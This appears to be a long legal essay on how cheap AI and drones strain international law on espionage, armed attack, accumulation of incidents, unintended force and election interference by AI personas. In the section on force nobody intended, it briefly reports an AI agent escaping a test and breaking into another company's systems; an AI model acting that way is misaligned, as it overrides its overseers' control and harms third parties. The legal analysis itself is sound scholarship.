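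His argument identifies a real inconsistency, but some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. The Trump administration withdrew the export controls on weights in May 2025. The controls are still evidence that one administration thought the weights needed protection, but not that its successor agreed on how to protect them. Saying that a victim of theft loses the capability also overstates the loss. The victim keeps its model but loses its lead over the thief. That may be serious, but spies have always caused the same kind of loss by stealing weapon designs.

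The main reply is that powerful states still gain more from spying than the rule would give them. The choice can be set out roughly. Let L be a state's yearly loss from foreign intrusions and a the share of it that a strict rule would prevent. Let G be its gain from its own intrusions and b the share it would have to give up. Self-interest favours the rule only if

aL > bG.

Suppose a state loses far more from foreign spying (L = 100) than it gains from its own (G = 40). If a rule stopped a tenth of foreign intrusions but made the state give up half of its own, the state would avoid 10 in losses and forgo 20 in gains. If cheaper hacking doubled both L and G, the state would still be worse off under the rule, avoiding 20 and forgoing 40. For the rule to benefit the state, losses would have to more than double while gains stayed the same, or other governments would have to obey it much better.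 The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a state can suffer heavily from spying and still reject a ban.

Compliance is the weakest part of the case for the rule. China has presented itself as a champion of cyber sovereignty since 2015 while intruding widely into other countries' networks. Russia's conduct contradicts its stated policy in the same way. An American president who accepted a strict rule might therefore restrict the NSA, or at least embarrass it, without stopping Chinese theft. Fidler concluded in 2021 that the United States, China and Russia shared no interest in stricter regulation of espionage because their rivalry had increased the need to spy.

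Kurosaki replies that, besides discouraging theft, the rule would open the way to countermeasures and give allies a shared finding that someone had broken the law. Without that finding, each ally can impose its own sanctions, but they have no common ground for a stronger response. His example is AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In a 2023 trial, the three countries connected their drones and retrained the AI models in flight. If an adversary had secretly copied the training data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling it a violation of sovereignty.

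He also thinks the balance could shift if Chinese hacking came to match American hacking, because a state that is more often a target has more to gain from protection. That is plausible, and cheap AI tools may hasten that shift by giving weaker services abilities that only a few once had. But his evidence on the law is mixed. The number of governments supporting the strict rule has grown, mainly through the members of the African Union, many of which have been targets far more often than attackers. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, Chinese agencies allegedly spied on delegations at the African Union's headquarters through a computer network that China had donated. China denied the allegation.

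Kurosaki argues that Washington can no longer put off choosing between its legal position and its claims about AI, but not that it must adopt the strict rule. The United States has put off the choice so far, and it opposed a dedicated group on international law in the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security, where other governments could have pressed it for an answer.

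## Whether many small attacks can amount to an armed attack

Copying files seldom raises the question of whether force was used, because the victim keeps its files and nobody gets hurt. A drone that hits a warehouse, or malware that wrecks a water pump, does raise it. On the prevailing view, the victim of one such incident has no right to use force in return. If an attacker can afford a new incident every few days, the victim needs to know whether it may count them together as one armed attack.

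### The gap between force and armed attack

In paragraph 191 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. It described the less grave forms by citing a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that states have a duty not to settle border disputes by force, carry out armed reprisals or organise armed bands to enter another country.

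In paragraph 195 the Court said it would treat a state's sending of armed bands across a border as an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it an armed attack, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular soldiers carried it out. The Court set no minimum number of casualties or value of damage, so governments have had to judge case by case whether an operation meets the threshold.

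The United States does not accept a gap between an illegal use of force and an armed attack. Its lawyers hold that self-defence is potentially available against any illegal use of force, and they rely on two other conditions to limit the response. Force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the situation requires. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of how governments apply the law on the use of force to cyber operations, found no other state that had publicly taken the American position on such operations. Switzerland and the members of the African Union are among the states that follow the Court in accepting the gap.

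A practical advantage of the American position is that an attacker gains nothing by keeping each attack just below the threshold. But it could also lead both governments to claim self-defence after every exchange of fire at a border. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because many lawyers accept that soldiers under fire may shoot back on the spot. They differ mainly on what a government may do afterwards, such as bombing the base the attackers came from.

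### Whether the gap depended on small attacks being rare

Neither passage of the judgment mentions how often small attacks happen or what they cost. The Court reasoned from texts that states had adopted, so these passages don't support the historical claim that judges had expense in mind. The more usual explanation for the gap is fear of escalation. The commission that arbitrated claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war held in 2005 that "localized border encounters between small infantry units" were not armed attacks, even if people died in them.

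In the early 1950s infiltrators repeatedly crossed from Jordan into Israel and killed civilians. In October 1953 Israeli troops raided the Jordanian-ruled village of Qibya and killed more than 60 people. Israel pointed to the earlier killings, but the Security Council censured it for the raid. Crossing the border on foot cost almost nothing, yet the Council still refused to accept large-scale retaliation. This counts against the idea that the gap between a use of force and an armed attack worked only because small attacks were expensive, although infiltrators on foot could do far less damage in a night than a hundred explosive drones.

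The idea that danger to soldiers limited small attacks is more plausible. A government that sent a patrol or a pilot across a border risked losing them, and the victim knew that firing back might kill them and start a larger conflict. Crewless aircraft remove both concerns.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, while the United States said it had been over international waters. President Trump prepared strikes on Iran and then cancelled them. He wrote on Twitter that a general had told him 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also told reporters that a person on board would have made a big difference. The United States reportedly responded with a cyber operation instead. The episode suggests that destroying a very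 expensive aircraft carries less risk of war if nobody is inside it.

Iran's legal claim went further than the Court's test would allow. It told the United Nations that the flight was a spying operation and that it had acted under Article 51. Fordoński (2026), a Polish lawyer, points out in *Armed attack under Article 5*, a study of drone incursions and the law of self-defence, that Iran relied on Article 51 although nobody had committed an armed attack against it. After five North Korean drones crossed the border in December 2022, South Korea sent its own drones north and called this part of its right to self-defence. Like Iran, it was responding to an intrusion that had hurt nobody.

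Deaths do not always bring a forceful collective response, however. Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians in 2012, and air strikes killed 33 Turkish soldiers in Syria in 2020. Turkey fired back both times. NATO held consultations under Article 4 of its treaty, which lets a member raise a threat to its security, and after the 2012 shelling it agreed to Turkey's request for Patriot air defence missiles. But the alliance did not use force against Syria. So the absence of deaths does not fully explain the alliance's restraint over drones.

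### Three cases in which the Court considered a series

A victim may argue that several incidents together amount to an armed attack even if none of them does alone. The Court has considered this doctrine, known as accumulation of events, in three cases. It has neither rejected the doctrine nor upheld a claim of self-defence based on it.

In the Nicaragua case the Court found that Nicaragua was responsible for some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. In paragraph 231 it said it had very little information about their circumstances or motives, which made it difficult to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. The word "collectively" implies that small incidents could sometimes count together.

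In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court concluded that a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf, even taken cumulatively, did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States. During the Iran-Iraq War, when both sides attacked shipping in the Gulf, the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States justified the 1987 attack as a response to a missile that had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and to a series of earlier incidents. In paragraph 64, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was responsible for all of them. The missile was fired from more than 100 kilometres away and could not have been aimed at that particular ship. Another damaged ship did not fly the American flag. The United States had no persuasive evidence that Iranians had fired on its helicopters, and nothing showed that the minelayers had meant to harm American vessels in particular.

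In *Oil Platforms*, the Court considered whether the incidents together amounted to an armed attack, which supports the doctrine that small attacks can be counted cumulatively. But it first discounted the weak incidents, which left few to count. It also did not exclude the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, so one grave incident might be enough even though a series of doubtful ones was not.

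In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda had sent troops deep into the Congo and claimed self-defence against rebels based there. The Court said in paragraph 146 that even if the rebels' attacks "could be regarded as cumulative in character", the Congo was not responsible for them. It therefore rejected Uganda's claim without deciding whether a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack.

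Taken together, the cases require a victim state to show what happened in each incident, who was behind it and that the attacker was targeting that state. This was difficult even with a few mines and missiles. A government facing hundreds of cheap incidents would have to do it for each one, to whatever standard of proof applies.

Governments have been more willing than the Court to endorse the doctrine, at least for cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a victim may treat smaller incidents as one armed attack if they are related, were carried out by the same attacker or by attackers acting in concert, and together reach the necessary scale and effects. Schmitt and Pakkam found that the states that had addressed the question agreed, and cited France and Singapore. NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level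 of an armed attack, though they would decide case by case. These governments have said only what they might do, and none has yet gone to war over an accumulation of small intrusions.

### Composite acts

Lawyers sometimes look to Article 15 of the UN's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which covers composite acts, for a firmer basis for counting small attacks together. A composite act is a breach made up of a series of actions that the rule itself defines as wrongful in aggregate. The breach occurs once the state has taken enough of these actions to complete the wrong, and it then dates back to the first one.

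The International Law Commission limited Article 15 to obligations that concern an aggregate of conduct rather than individual acts. Its examples include genocide, apartheid and crimes against humanity. One racist arrest is unlawful, but it takes a system of such acts to make apartheid. Article 15 therefore sets the date and duration of a breach of such an obligation, but it cannot turn a rule about single acts into a rule about patterns.

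The ban on force applies to each act separately. A state that fires on its neighbour 200 times has committed up to 200 breaches, each of which can be established without Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the rule on breaches made up of a series of acts. Article 15 doesn't help with self-defence either, because Article 51 of the UN Charter permits the victim to act once an armed attack occurs and imposes no duty that an attacker could breach through a series. Anyone who wants to count small incidents together has to argue that the words "armed attack" can cover a campaign, and Article 15 is at most an analogy.

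It would be more useful for states to redefine one of the lesser rules. If they adopted Canada's view that a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty even if no single one does, the sovereignty rule would partly concern patterns of activity. If the 150th intrusion completed the breach, then under Article 15 the wrong would run from the first, and the victim could claim reparation for all 150, though it would still have no right to use force.

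### Necessity and proportionality when incidents are cheap

Even after a clear armed attack, force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Both sides agreed on these conditions in the Nicaragua case, and states universally accept them.

Necessity is difficult for the victim of a single small incident, because the attack is usually over before the government can reply. Bombing the attacker the following week looks like punishment, and the 1970 declaration forbids armed reprisals. Frequent incidents change this, since the victim can argue that the attack is still going on. If incidents arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in the next week is

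1 − e^(−7r/365).

If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a given week is about 7 percent at four incidents a year and about 98 percent at 200. By making attacks more frequent, a low price per attack can strengthen the victim's claim that waiting would be useless. It does not show that the next incident will be grave, so the victim still needs the doctrine of accumulation.

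Governments also disagree about how early they may act. Schmitt and Pakkam describe a traditional view that the attack must be about to begin, and a newer view that a state may strike when it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Australia supports the newer view and points out that an attacker could launch a devastating cyber operation in a split second. The African Union's members call anticipatory self-defence controversial, and France accepts it only against an imminent and certain attack. A victim that relied on both accumulation and the newer view could use force after several minor incidents, before any serious one had happened, and few governments would want their rivals to have that right.

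Proportionality creates a different problem, because lawyers measure it in two ways. One way is to compare the response with the harm suffered. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court found that an American operation against several Iranian targets was disproportionate as a response to the mining of one warship, which did not sink and whose crew survived. The other way is to compare the response with the force needed to stop the attack. The two measures may give similar results for an attack by a few ships or a single infantry unit.

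When weapons are cheap, the force needed to stop a series of attacks can exceed the harm they have caused. Suppose ten drones costing $35,000 each do $500,000 of damage to a depot. The attacker can replace all ten for $350,000, so shooting them down hardly affects the next raid. Ending the campaign might require destroying the drone factory, which could kill dozens of workers. That would be excessive compared with the damage to the depot, but it might be the least force that would stop the attacks.

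The victim would first have to show that milder measures had failed. If interceptors over its own territory stop most drones, or a software fix closes the way into its networks, force on the attacker's territory is harder to call necessary. Cheaper defence therefore weakens the legal case for striking back.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, drones flew into Poland. Poland told the Security Council the next day that it had recorded 19 incursions. Fordoński writes of up to 30 suspected drones, and his argument assumes that more than 20 of them were on a separate mission from those approaching the main target. The figure of 19 is better supported because Poland formally reported it, and it makes his assumption harder to support.

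Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s, supported by an Italian surveillance aircraft and NATO refuelling planes, shot down several drones and let others crash in unpopulated areas. Nobody was hurt, but the airports in Warsaw, Rzeszów and Lublin closed temporarily. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4. NATO's leaders and the Polish government said there was no basis for finding an armed attack under Article 5, the alliance's collective defence commitment. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen defences along its eastern edge.

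Fordoński still thinks the incident was an armed attack. He argues that Russia ran two operations at once, sending one group of drones towards the logistics hub at Rzeszów-Jasionka, which handles about 95 percent of the aid entering Ukraine, and the others deep into Poland to show that the alliance could not prevent violations of its territory. He relies on the view that an attack on a single vital target can be an armed attack, and he treats NATO's security guarantee as a second, intangible target. Because four allied states destroyed the drones threatening the hub, he concludes that they exercised collective self-defence under Article 5 without saying so.

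He has some support. Schmitt also described the intrusions as an armed attack. Another scholar whom Fordoński cites thinks that a large drone attack can qualify even if the victim intercepts it and suffers no damage. Poland told the Security Council that it had shot the drones down "pre-emptively", a word that suggests self-defence, and Latvia explicitly referred to self-defence.

The case against treating the drones as an attack is stronger. Poland's foreign minister said they were all duds, and pictures showed that many carried extra fuel tanks where explosives might have been. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys made of foam and plywood, and their routes avoided big cities. Their direction of flight is not enough evidence that unarmed drones attacked a heavily defended hub. The claim that they attacked a security guarantee is even harder to fit to the Court's test, which looks at scale and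 effects.

Fordoński also assumes that the allies needed a right of self-defence to shoot, but states have long claimed the power to act against military aircraft that enter their airspace without permission. After shooting down an American U-2 in 1960, the Soviet Union asked the Security Council to condemn the flight as aggression, and the Council refused. Buchan (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Reading, cites that vote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* as evidence that flying into another state's airspace is not in itself a use of force, although it may be an unlawful threat of force. Buchan thinks the same applies to sending an AI-enabled military system across a border. If the intrusion into Poland was not a use of force, it could not have been an armed attack.

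What NATO said doesn't settle the question, because Article 5 may be narrower than Article 51. The governments that drafted NATO's treaty in 1949 took "armed attack" to mean an attack grave enough to endanger international peace and security. NATO members could also have political reasons to avoid the term. But Poland, which had the most to gain from a finding of armed attack, chose not to ask for one.

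The best point in Fordoński's favor is that the crews over Poland could not see whether a drone carried a bomb. That uncertainty made it reasonable to shoot the drones down, but it would not have justified strikes on Russian launch sites the next day, by which time the Poles had examined the wreckage.

Other incursions followed within days. On 13 September a drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. On 19 September three Russian fighter jets flew over Estonian waters for about 12 minutes, and Estonia asked for its own Article 4 consultations. NATO's council then condemned a "pattern of increasingly irresponsible behaviour" and listed violations against several other members. It said the allies would use all necessary military and non-military tools to defend themselves, in accordance with international law. These violations could have supported a cumulative argument, but the council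 did not call the pattern an armed attack. Incidents that cause no harm may not amount to an armed attack, however many there are.

### Two hundred incidents in a year

A hypothetical example shows the uses and limits of adding incidents together. One state sends 200 drones over a neighbour's border in a year, at a total cost of $7 million. Of these, 160 crash in open country and harm nothing, 36 do an average of $50,000 in damage each to buildings or vehicles, and four injure one person each. The victim state can prove who sent every drone.

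| Approach | A drone that crashes in a field | A drone that injures someone | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each incident judged alone | Breach of sovereignty | Probably force, but no armed attack | No armed attack |
| Accumulation of events | Breach of sovereignty | Probably force, but no armed attack | Probably no armed attack at this level of harm |
| United States | Breach of sovereignty | Armed attack, permitting a small reply | A pattern that affects how much force is necessary |

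On Buchan's view, the 160 harmless flights involve no force, so they add nothing to the total. Scholars disagree about whether the 36 cases of property damage count, because some think Article 2(4) bans even the smallest use of force, while Buchan thinks it covers only force that is serious enough. If all 36 count, the year's harm comes to $1.8 million and four injuries. A single bombardment that caused this much harm might well be a frontier incident rather than an armed attack, and spreading the harm over a year does not make it graver.

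If the attacker sent ten times as many drones and the proportions held, the damage would be $18 million, with 40 people injured. A government could then make a serious argument that it had suffered an armed attack. The larger campaign would cost $70 million, which many states could afford. If the incidents are counted together, spending more lets the attacker do more harm but also brings it closer to the threshold. If each incident is judged separately, the attacker can keep spending without ever reaching it.

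Brief cyber disruptions are harder to add together across a year than deaths or destroyed buildings. Suppose 200 intrusions in a year each cut the electricity to 5,000 different homes for three hours. Together they would affect a million homes, more than four times the number of customers who lost power in the 2015 attack on Ukraine. The total of three million home-hours would equal a blackout of 125,000 homes for a full day. Yet each household would lose power for only three hours, which could also happen in a storm. Singapore's example of an armed attack is a sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure, and many short outages do not add up to the same effects.

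Poor evidence also reduces the total. If the victim can connect only 80 of the 200 incidents to the same state, only those 80 count, so the attacker has a reason to make each one look different.

### Force that nobody intended

AI-enabled weapons may also cause a state to use force without meaning to. A drone may mistake one person for another, or malware may spread to a country that its makers had no dispute with. Most scholars who have considered the matter think that Article 2(4) requires intention, usually a hostile intention towards the harmed state. On that view, a government that aims at one country and hits another by mistake has not breached Article 2(4) with respect to the country it hit.

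Buchan disagrees and would hold a state responsible for the force it causes, whatever it intended. One of his main examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from an outdated map. China did not explicitly cite the ban on force, and advocates of the intention requirement rely on that omission. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia said it violated the UN Charter. He also cites recent statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that a state intended or could reasonably have expected, and the African Union also refers to expected effects.

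He limits responsibility through causation. A state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen. A government breaches the ban if it sends a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes on a village, but not if freak weather brings the drone down. The same test applies to interference by others. A state that knows an enemy can jam its drone or trick its software into misreading a target is responsible for the result, but not for a sophisticated and unprecedented form of sabotage.

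This is stricter than a duty to take care. A state that did everything reasonable to contain its malware could still be responsible if it should have known that the malware might escape. A state that deploys a poorly tested system would be responsible for almost anything the system did, because it could not rule anything out. Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Law School, reaches a similar conclusion from the opacity of AI. When nobody can reconstruct why a system acted, the facts needed to apply a rule based on intention may not exist.

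Buchan also imagined software that its makers had programmed only to copy data but that decided by itself to delete data or shut networks down. He thought technology was not yet that advanced. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped OpenAI's test and broke into another company's systems. That incident makes such conduct easier to foresee, so a government could hardly claim to be surprised if its own agent did something similar.

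His account of state practice is less persuasive than his policy argument. The embassy statements fit his reading, but he admits that none expressly cited the ban on force. In the cyber statements, governments explain which effects they will consider when they classify an operation, but they say little about fault. On policy, he argues that if intention were required, a state could send out unreliable weapons and avoid the ban whenever they went wrong, and the victim would have to prove a foreign government's intent.

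Even if a state were responsible for a use of force, the victim would not automatically have a right of self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* the Court gave weight to whether the attacker intended to harm American ships in particular. If that reasoning still holds, a stray swarm could breach the ban on force without being an armed attack. The victim could then demand reparation and take countermeasures, but could not use force in self-defence against the state that had lost control of the swarm.

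### Mistaken self-defence

The defender can make mistakes too. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook it for a fighter jet, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said it had acted in self-defence against what it believed was an attack. Iran replied that a mistaken identification would not have made the shooting lawful. The United States later paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility.

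Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which suggests that a sincere belief that one is occurring is not enough. In *Oil Platforms* the Court described the requirement of necessity as strict and objective, with no room for discretion. Under Buchan's theory, too, a state breaches the ban on force if its ship's AI-enabled air defences misidentify an aircraft and shoot it down, provided the error was foreseeable.

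Others would allow for reasonable errors. The Tallinn Manual's experts would judge a decision to use force by the information available when the state made it. Marko Milanovic, also a law professor at Reading, tentatively suggested in 2020 that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a defensive reaction in an emergency that leaves no time to deliberate. That fits the *Vincennes* better than it fits a government that has spent a year adding up incidents and had time to check them.

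Automated defences make the distinction hard to apply. A system that fires within seconds leaves its operators no time to deliberate, but the government had months to decide how the system should behave. It would be reasonable to judge the mistake by the care taken in testing and setting up the system, and not only by what happened in the seconds before it fired.

Even an accurate detection system can make many mistakes if most of the objects it watches are harmless. Suppose it assesses 10,000 drones and other small aircraft in a year, of which 200 are hostile. It recognises 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will raise 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about a third of its alarms will be wrong. If the system fires automatically, it will shoot at hobbyists' drones and other innocent aircraft. If it only records attacks, the government's list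 will include 98 that never happened, and a claim of armed attack based on the total would rest partly on the government's own errors.

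## Whether mass influence operations count as unlawful intervention

Fake social media accounts that argue about another country's election cause no injury or physical damage, so the rules on force do not apply to them. The ban on intervention is the rule most likely to apply, but it is unclear whether persuading a country's voters can amount to coercing the country.

### What the Court required

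In paragraph 205 of its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice set two conditions for unlawful intervention. The interference must concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. It must also involve coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

An election plainly meets the first condition. The Court gave much less guidance on coercion, because it defined only the aspects of the rule relevant to a dispute about armed rebels. Its clear examples were military action and support for armed groups inside another state. It held that funding the Contras was intervention but not a use of force, and it did not treat American cuts in aid and trade as a breach of the customary rule. The Court did not discuss persuasion in this part of the judgment.

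### Why states left propaganda alone

Lipovský (2024), in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, suggests a historical reason for the law's tolerance of propaganda. Before mass communication, a state could hardly deliver propaganda without entering the target's territory, which the rules on force already limited, so states took little interest in regulating propaganda itself. In his view, the internet removed this reason.

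This is a version of the cost assumption, but it concerns the difficulty of delivery, and he does not mention the labour of writing, translating and running false identities. Radio also complicates his account, because broadcasts crossed borders easily by the 1930s and some states did react. In 1936 the League of Nations sponsored a treaty against broadcasts that incited war or unrest abroad or spread news the broadcaster should have known was false. Germany, Italy and the United States did not join, and the treaty never led to a general ban.

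Governments give a different reason today. In the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, Canada, Denmark and the Czech Republic distinguish coercion from persuasion and criticism, and Canada and the Czech Republic also exclude propaganda. They reason that the audience stays free to disagree. None of them mentions how much work propaganda takes, so there is little support for the historical claim that lawmakers had labour costs in mind.

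The functional claim, that tolerating influence campaigns worked only while the labour they required kept them small, is more plausible. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, had employees pose as American activists online before the 2016 presidential election. According to a 2018 American indictment, more than 80 employees worked on the operation aimed at the United States, and the wider project, which also had other targets, cost over $1.25 million a month.

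Suppose a state wants 5,000 false identities, each posting 20 times a day for 30 days. At three minutes per post, people would need 5,000 hours a day to write the posts, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. An AI model using 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per post, at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, could write all three million posts for $3,000. Registering accounts, hiding their origin and replacing those that platforms remove would cost more than generating the posts.

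### Two readings of coercion

On the narrower reading, a state coerces another by compelling it to make a decision it would not otherwise make. The Netherlands, Norway and Italy define coercion roughly this way. This definition fits demands backed by pressure, as in Canada's example of a cyber operation that disrupts a gas pipeline and so compels a government to change its position in energy talks.

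Under the wider reading, an operation is coercive if it deprives the target of control over the matter, even if nobody demanded anything. Australia had adopted this reading by 2019. Braverman, in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech as Britain's attorney general, moved the United Kingdom towards it by describing coercion as depriving a state of its "freedom of control". She said governments should be ready to call disruptive operations coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act the victim was forced to take. The change matters especially to Britain because it recognises no separate sovereignty rule in cyberspace that it could invoke instead.

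The narrower reading of coercion fits vote tampering poorly. In 2014, attackers broke into a computer at Ukraine's election commission and changed the presidential result to show a far-right candidate as the winner. Hackers who do this make no demand, and if they succeed completely the government never finds out, so it is hard to say that they compelled it to decide something. Yet Britain, Australia, Israel, New Zealand and the Czech Republic all treat changing an election's result in this way as unlawful intervention, and no government has publicly argued the opposite. Their agreement is easier to explain if coercion includes loss of control.

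### Thousands of fake personas

Suppose the 5,000 identities belong to AI agents that pose as local citizens, support one presidential candidate and reply individually to undecided voters, all without hacking anything.

Mass influence operations are probably lawful on the narrower reading. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, considered software that spreads election disinformation on its own. He called this a noxious form of influence but "not necessarily coercive", because voters can still decide for themselves. To be coercive, an operation must in effect remove the voter's choice, as disrupting voting machines does. He wrote before chatbots could argue fluently with millions of people, but his reasoning rests on the voter's freedom to decide, so better software would not by itself change the answer.

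Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2019 that covert manipulation might still reach the threshold. Voters don't know that a foreign government is addressing them, or that it may have chosen them using their personal data, so the target state can't keep its political debate open enough for a free and fair election. This argument depends on the deception and doesn't require the foreign state to change anyone's vote.

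The argument fits the wider reading, but it may be too broad. Any secret attempt to influence another country's public could count as coercion, and the word would no longer separate unlawful intervention from ordinary interference. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* accepts that the traditional test works badly here and calls it increasingly outdated. Braverman did not go that far. Her election examples were interfering with vote-counting systems and stopping people from registering to vote, and she stressed that states are free to express views about one another's affairs.

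The case is stronger if the personas attack the ability to vote.

| Conduct | Compelling a decision | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Openly broadcasting support for a candidate | Lawful | Lawful |
| 5,000 fake personas arguing for a candidate | Probably lawful | Disputed |
| The same personas announcing a false polling date | Uncertain | Probably unlawful if many people miss the vote |
| Changing the vote count | Unlawful, though the reading fits poorly | Unlawful |

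Real campaigns mix these types. The 2016 Russian operation also aimed to keep some Americans from voting. Lipovský places the operation in a grey zone, neither widely recognised as a violation nor clearly legal.

#### Where scale counts

Governments that discuss disinformation often mention its scale. Austria would count "large-scale" campaigns meant to force another state to change its behaviour as unlawful intervention. Poland refers to a wide-scale, targeted campaign, particularly if it causes civil unrest that the state must deal with. Germany would judge an operation individually or as part of a wider campaign, and asks whether it significantly erodes trust in political institutions or dissuades large groups from voting. Iran's armed forces list mass messages sent to voters to affect an election result.

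The number of operations matters more legally for intervention than it does under most views of espionage. But Germany and Poland focus mainly on how the messages affect the country, so a million posts that nobody reads would not meet either state's test. Austria's position is less consistent. It requires an attempt to compel a change in behaviour, but its example is a campaign meant to sow distrust, which eventually makes the government resign.

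Gooden found in *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* that only seven of 42 published national positions directly address disinformation, and six of those do so in connection with intervention. Italy, which she does not count, says only that attempts to manipulate voting behaviour need more study.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The sitting president then published intelligence documents reporting that some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become highly active two weeks before the vote. The documents also compared the campaign with Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova.

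The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. The judges based their decision mainly on breaches of campaign law, including undeclared funding and opaque use of digital technology and AI. They applied Romanian law and did not decide whether another state had intervened, although Lipovský cites the decision as an annulment for foreign interference.

The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, part of the governing coalition. The party said it had paid for something else. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general blamed Russia for an online manipulation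 campaign.

Even with firm proof of Russian responsibility, Romania would have had trouble showing intervention under its own 2021 position, which requires a causal link between the coercive act and the effect on the state's affairs. Georgescu's sudden rise shows that something moved voters, but it does not establish how many of them the accounts moved. The annulment could support either side. Romania had to abandon an election halfway through, which looks like a loss of control, but its own court made that decision, and the country elected a president in May 2025.

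### Whether AI persuasion changes votes

Several governments consider an operation's effects when deciding whether it is unlawful intervention, so evidence on persuasion is directly relevant to the law. The largest experiment is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Conversation changed opinions roughly 40 to 50 percent more than a written message did. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. In the conversations the researchers followed up, about two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

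In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, but the researchers measured stated preferences rather than actual votes.

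Participants in both studies had agreed to have the conversation, unlike voters who scroll past a stranger's post. Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to a covert campaign by secretly posting over 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. Their draft reported that the comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. They dropped publication after an outcry, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary voters because the forum's users come to have their views challenged.

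The best evidence on a real foreign campaign predates AI agents. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched Americans' Twitter feeds with their 2016 survey answers and found no meaningful link between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. AI makes posts cheaper to write, but a campaign still has to reach people who might change their minds.

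By May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen groups from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI to make political material, and a pro-Russian campaign had probably cloned journalists' voices. Google reported no breakthrough in what such campaigns could do. Its findings are limited to what it could observe and do not directly measure how audiences reacted.

Small effects can still matter in a close race. Suppose a campaign reaches one million voters in an electorate of 10 million and persuades one in 200 of them to switch from one leading candidate to the other. That moves 5,000 votes and changes the margin by 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Few elections are that close, and even when one is, it would be hard to prove that the campaign decided it. A rule that requires a proven effect would therefore rarely cover such a campaign. The African Union and Costa Rica, however,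 accept that an unsuccessful attempt can be unlawful.

### Who would use a wider rule

A broader definition of coercion would also give governments a legal argument against speech they dislike. Iran's armed forces already list "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" as gross intervention. China says no state may use information technology to support separatists who undermine another country's social stability. Under such wording, a government could accuse a foreign broadcaster of intervention for interviewing dissidents and then claim a right to take countermeasures against the broadcaster's home state.

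Supporters of a wider rule recognize that it could restrict legitimate speech. Austria expressly protects open criticism of another state's human rights record on social media. Costa Rica, which has one of the broadest definitions, warned that measures against disinformation may restrict the right to receive and share information, as Gooden notes.

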